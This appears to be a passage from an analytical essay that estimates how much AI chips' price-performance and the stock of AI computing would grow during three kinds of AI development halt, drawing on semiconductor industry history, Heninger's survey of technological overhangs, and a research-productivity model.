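The number of companies that could afford a new node had been falling for years by the time GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm in August 2018. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at the 90 nm node in 2004, $170 million at 32/28 nm in 2010 and $270 million at 16/14 nm in 2014. Only products with very large sales can justify such costs.

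GlobalFoundries said that it canceled its 7 nm process for business reasons and that the process had no serious technical problems. Its revenue was about $6 billion a year, compared with about $34 billion at TSMC, so it had to spread the same kind of development cost over far fewer sales. AMD, its most important customer for advanced chips, took its 7 nm orders to TSMC.

Buyers clearly wanted 7 nm chips, but they didn't want enough of them from GlobalFoundries. TSMC introduced 5 nm in 2020 and 3 nm in 2022, so losing a competitor didn't visibly slow progress at the frontier. It may have made chips more expensive. TSMC's gross margin rose from 48% in 2018 to about 60% in 2022, though a chip shortage and difficulties at Samsung and Intel also contributed to the increase.

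Nvidia and AMD were among the customers that skipped the 20 nm generation because its transistors were hardly any cheaper, and their graphics chips stayed at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016. Better design still improved price-performance for a few years. Nvidia's GTX 980, launched in 2014 at $549, was slightly faster than the GTX 780 Ti, which used the same process and had cost $699 a year earlier. Design might bring similar gains during a halt if Nvidia kept its engineers.

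### Heninger's search for overhangs

Jeffrey Heninger looked for any technology that had jumped ahead after a pause. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, he describes checking several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 21 case studies of technological progress and one with 135 data sets, mostly on costs and production.

He looked for steady progress, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. He counted this pattern as an overhang only if an outside event, such as a war or a ban, caused the pause and the later growth came from inputs that had improved during it. In AI, chips would be such an input.

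Heninger found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War stopped record attempts while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The record rose very fast for two years after the first jet-powered record run in 1963, but it didn't quite return to the old trend before stalling again.

Jet engines improved during that pause because record-breaking cars were a negligible part of their market. Heninger notes that AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, so he expects both would improve more slowly if governments restricted AI. His one near-example fits RobertM's argument that demand matters, but a single case can't prove it.

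He suggests other reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, and investors and skilled people leave a field that seems to have no future. Both could limit what developers do after a halt, even if chips had kept improving.

Critics replied that overhangs may be rare only because pauses are rare. Few governments have ever stopped an important technology and then allowed it again, so a search through hundreds of ordinary technologies is unlikely to find such a case. This objection is strong enough that Heninger's results are only weak evidence that a halt wouldn't lead to an overhang, though they are still a good reason not to assume that it would.

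The critics' own example was naval construction. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of the great powers' fleets until the end of 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime, and during the Second World War the United States built well over a hundred aircraft carriers. One critic calculated that wartime construction came to more than eight times the country's carrier fleet at the start of the war, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one.

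Heninger found data on total tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps Italy's, but not for the other great powers. A naval history writer then persuaded him not to trust the data, which mixed warships with supply ships and in places seemed wrong by a factor of ten. The writer also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have built them with or without the treaty.

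The aircraft are a better parallel for chips than the number of carriers. They improved while the treaty limited the ships, because air forces and airlines were also buying them. The number of carriers mostly reflects how much the United States was willing to spend. Spending could also surge after an AI halt, especially if the halt ended because of a conflict between countries, but that would happen whether or not chips had become cheaper.

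## Estimated improvement under three kinds of halt

No past slump lasted long enough to show how fast chips would improve during a ten-year halt. But the equation for research productivity, combined with budgets inferred from chip companies' accounts, gives a rough estimate. After a ten-year full research halt, a dollar of chips would buy about 7 times as much computing as at the start, compared with 14 times without a halt. Several inputs are guesses, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast.

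### From research effort to better chips

The equation links the growth rate *g* to research effort *R* and the level of technology *A*:

g = θ · R · A^(−β)

Multiplying by *A* gives the amount of improvement per year:

dA/dt = θ · R · A^(1−β)

Let *A* be 1 when the halt begins, and let *g0* be the growth rate at that moment. If companies then hold research at a fixed fraction *k* of its starting level:

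dA/dt = k · g0 · A^(1−β)

Now multiply both sides by β · A^(β−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of A^β, and *A* drops out of the right side:

d(A^β)/dt = β · k · g0

So A^β rises in a straight line from 1, and taking the root gives the level after *t* years:

A(t) = (1 + β · k · g0 · t)^(1/β)

For transistor density, *β* is about 0.2 and *g0* about 0.35. If research effort falls by half and stays there for ten years, the term in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 10 = 1.35. Raising it to the fifth power gives a 4.5-fold gain in density, about a third of the 14-fold gain from constant effort. After five years at half effort, the gain is 2.2-fold.

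In this equation, the gain depends only on the total amount of research that companies do, so half the effort for ten years gives the same gain as full effort for five.

The same *β* seems to fit price-performance. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) compares the price-performance of chips with cumulative spending on chip research. For GPUs between 2006 and 2022, each doubling of cumulative spending coincided with 5.2 doublings of price-performance. That number is 1/*β*, so *β* is about 0.19. Other periods give 4.3 and 7.1 doublings, which put *β* at 0.23 and 0.14. This support is only partly independent, because Davidson took most of the spending data from Bloom and colleagues.

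### How much research each halt would remove

The calculation starts from the baseline of 30% a year, so *g0* is 0.262. Without a halt, research would have to grow by about 5% a year to sustain that rate.

A halt would affect AI-specific work, such as accelerator design and high-bandwidth memory, more than work on transistors. Dally's figures for transistors imply that AI-specific work accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the baseline growth, so the calculation assumes half.

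A cap on training runs would cut chip orders by 3% to 6%. If research spending falls by about two-thirds of the percentage that revenue does, it would end up 3% lower than it would have been without a halt, but it would keep growing.

The earlier estimates for a full research halt were that research would fall by 43% at Nvidia and 8% at TSMC. If Nvidia represents AI-specific work and TSMC represents the rest, total research falls by about a quarter. The calculation then keeps it at that level, assuming that customers gradually run out of new uses for existing models.

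In a general AI downturn, TSMC might cut its research budget by a quarter if it lost all its AI customers. AI-specific research might fall by three-quarters. JDS Uniphase cut its research by only half after losing almost 80% of its revenue, but some AI chip designers would probably close altogether. On these estimates, total research would fall by half and stay there.

The cuts take effect after two and a half years, because products already in development would still come out. Until then, chips improve by 30% a year. For a ten-year full research halt, the sum is:

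1.3^2.5 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.262 × 7.5)^5 = 1.93 × 3.64 = 7.0

| Type of halt | Research after the delay | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | One-time price effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Grows 5% a year | 2.2× | 3.7× | 13.8× | – |
| Run cap | 3% below the no-halt path | 2.2× | 3.6× | 13.1× | None |
| Full research halt | Falls 25%, then level | 2.1× | 3.1× | 7.0× | 1.4× |
| General AI downturn | Falls 50%, then level | 2.1× | 2.6× | 4.7× | 2× |

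After three years, the type of halt makes little difference to chips' performance per dollar. After ten years, performance per dollar is half what it would have been without a halt if there is a full research halt, and about a third if there is a downturn. It still improves by about 16% a year in a full research halt and 12% a year in a downturn.

The price effect has its own column because it could vanish when demand returned. A factor of 1.4 corresponds to Nvidia returning to its pre-boom margin, and a factor of 2 to a 50% margin. If the discount lasted, buyers would get more computing per dollar than they would have without a halt until late in the seventh year of a full research halt, or about the middle of the eighth year of a downturn.

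### Which inputs matter most

The length of the halt matters most. In a full research halt, price-performance is 3% below the no-halt level after three years, 17% below after five and 49% below after ten.

The next table shows the ten-year gain in a full research halt when one other input changes at a time. In the central case, the gain is 7.0×.

| Input | Less favorable to progress | More favorable to progress |
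|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of other AI uses, such as inference | 1.5-fold: 6.2× | 3-fold: 8.6× |
| Research after the cut | Level: 7.0× | Grows 5% a year: 9.0× |
| AI-specific share of progress | 65%: 6.4× | 25%: 7.9× |
| Delay before cuts take effect | 2 years: 6.6× | 3 years: 7.4× |
| *β* | 0.23: 6.9× | 0.14: 7.4× |

The changes in the first two rows go together, because if inference kept tripling, chip companies would have growing sales and good reason to expand research again. With both changes, the ten-year gain is 11.5×, not far below the 13.8× without a halt. The gain therefore depends more on whether people keep finding new uses for frozen models than on anything about the chips themselves.

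The exact value of *β* makes surprisingly little difference, because most of the loss here comes directly from the cut in research.

The AI-specific share matters more in a downturn, where the ten-year gain ranges from 4.2× to 5.7×. The gain also depends on which research one counts. Davidson's model counts all semiconductor research, about $80 billion in 2022. The combined gap at Nvidia and TSMC, $8.6 billion a year, is about a tenth of that, and a cut of that size would give a ten-year gain of about 8.6×. Counting only AI-specific research makes the cut 43% and the gain 5.3×. Davidson thinks the narrower category is probably more relevant in the short run and the broader one in the long run, when progress may need entirely new kinds of hardware.

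All these figures assume that cutting research by a quarter cuts the rate of progress by a quarter. That may be too pessimistic, since companies would presumably drop their least promising projects first. Bloom and colleagues also tried a version in which extra research in any one year has diminishing returns, so doubling it speeds up progress by only about 68%. On that assumption, the ten-year gain rises to 8.0×.

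The totals depend heavily on the baseline. If chips would otherwise have kept improving at the recent rate estimated by Epoch AI, 49% a year, the ten-year gain would be 54× without a halt and 17× with a full research halt. An opponent of halts could reasonably say that 17× is still a large overhang.

### Fewer chips can matter more than slower progress

A halt would affect the number of chips much sooner than their quality, and that number would limit what developers could use immediately after the halt.

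In this example, a halt lasts three years, and the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing speed, would otherwise have tripled every year. In a full research halt, the uses that continue start with 81% of the stock and double every year, so after three years they need 0.81 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 6.5 times the original stock. The table's figures for the downturn are based on these uses growing by only 20% a year.

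| After three years | Stock of AI computing | Price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 27× | 2.2× |
| Run cap | 26–27× | 2.2× |
| Full research halt | 6.5× | 2.1× |
| General AI downturn | 1.4× | 2.1× |

A full research halt would leave the stock about a quarter as large as it would have been without one. Slower improvement accounts for at most about 3% of that difference, and the rest comes from buying fewer chips. Assuming that the stock would otherwise have tripled each year for three years may be too high, but if it would have grown 2.6-fold a year instead, a full research halt would still leave it 63% smaller.

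The effect of slower improvement grows with time, and after ten years a dollar would buy half as much computing as it otherwise would have. A modest slowdown in the growth of chip spending could still have a larger effect. If the yearly growth factor for spending were 10% lower than it would have been, spending in the tenth year would be 65% lower.

If the labs took back their old 19% share when a three-year full research halt ended, they would have 6.5 times as much computing for research as when they stopped, compared with 27 times as much if there had been no halt.

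A run cap, the mildest halt, leaves the largest hardware overhang because companies keep building data centers almost as fast as before. When the cap ends, a developer could go straight to a run about 26 times as large. This fits the LessWrong commenter's guess that capping only the largest runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem. But the jump might be less dangerous, because researchers would have spent those years studying models just below the cap.

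In a downturn, chips could be very cheap when the halt ended, but there would be few spare ones. Developers would have to take computing power from paying customers or wait for new factories.

### How published forecasts treat hardware

Many AI forecasts assume that chips improve at a fixed rate. The part of an overhang that comes from chips would then depend only on how long a halt lasts. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year however much anyone spends on it, and argue from this that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders' performance.

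Assuming a fixed rate of improvement makes a large difference over a long halt. If performance per dollar improved 1.4-fold a year, a training run that cost $1 billion when the halt began would cost about $35 million ten years later, even with no improvement in algorithms. With the gains estimated above, it would cost about $140 million after a full research halt and $210 million after a downturn, leaving aside any discounts. The halt would be easier to enforce at the higher prices, because fewer groups could afford to break it.

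Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a slower rate of improvement, about 1.3-fold a year, and conclude that inspectors would have to monitor more computing over time. This would hold even if chips improved more slowly, but inspectors would have longer to prepare.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model a slowdown in spending. They use OpenAI's projections, in which its computing grows more slowly from about 2028, but assume that the amount of computing each dollar buys keeps growing at the 2018–2025 rate. In their model, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives about four years later than the trend would suggest. If lower spending also slowed chip progress, the delay would be longer. Assuming a fixed rate therefore makes slowdowns look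 less effective and overhangs look larger.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) assumes that a lab's total computing doubles every six months, even during a pause. After a year, the lab has four times as much. It can then follow the research path it would have taken without the pause using one-eighth of its computing instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. If its computing had grown only 1.6-fold, like the world's stock in the first year of the full research halt above, it would need 31% of its computing for that research.

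Gan's model also gives a measure of the overhang. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing used, so a lab that put half its chips back on capabilities after a year would work twice as fast as when it stopped. If its computing had grown only 1.6-fold, it would work 27% faster. Gan's assumption of faster growth is more reasonable for a lab that moves its chips to safety research than for one that gives them up, but somebody still has to pay for the new chips.

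In Davidson's model, hardware progress depends on research spending. In a summary on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson contrasts this with *Bio Anchors*, an earlier forecast that extends the trend of doubling every 2.5 years. Because progress in the model depends on cumulative research, it responds slowly when the growth of research budgets changes. If the growth rate of yearly spending suddenly rose from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10% growth. A halt that only stopped budgets from growing would similarly take years to have much effect. A halt that cut budgets in half would halve the rate of progress as soon as the products already in development ran out.

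Davidson designed the model to study rapid growth in AI investment, not a halt. It also leaves out how scarcity affects chip prices, so it would miss the early discounts.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, uses nearly the same equation for hardware. It adds two features that would make an overhang smaller, because both would hinder a developer rushing to buy chips after a halt. Hardware progress improves only newly bought chips, whereas software progress improves all of them, and each extra chip costs more when buyers try to expand very quickly. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

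Chip progress could also affect how much developers are willing to spend. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) estimates that if hardware stopped improving, the current fivefold yearly growth in training spending would be too fast to be profitable, even under the paper's most generous assumptions. If a long halt slowed chip progress, developers might resume training with smaller budgets as well as less computing per dollar. Calculating an overhang by multiplying separate trends for chips and budgets, as Logan did, leaves out this connection.
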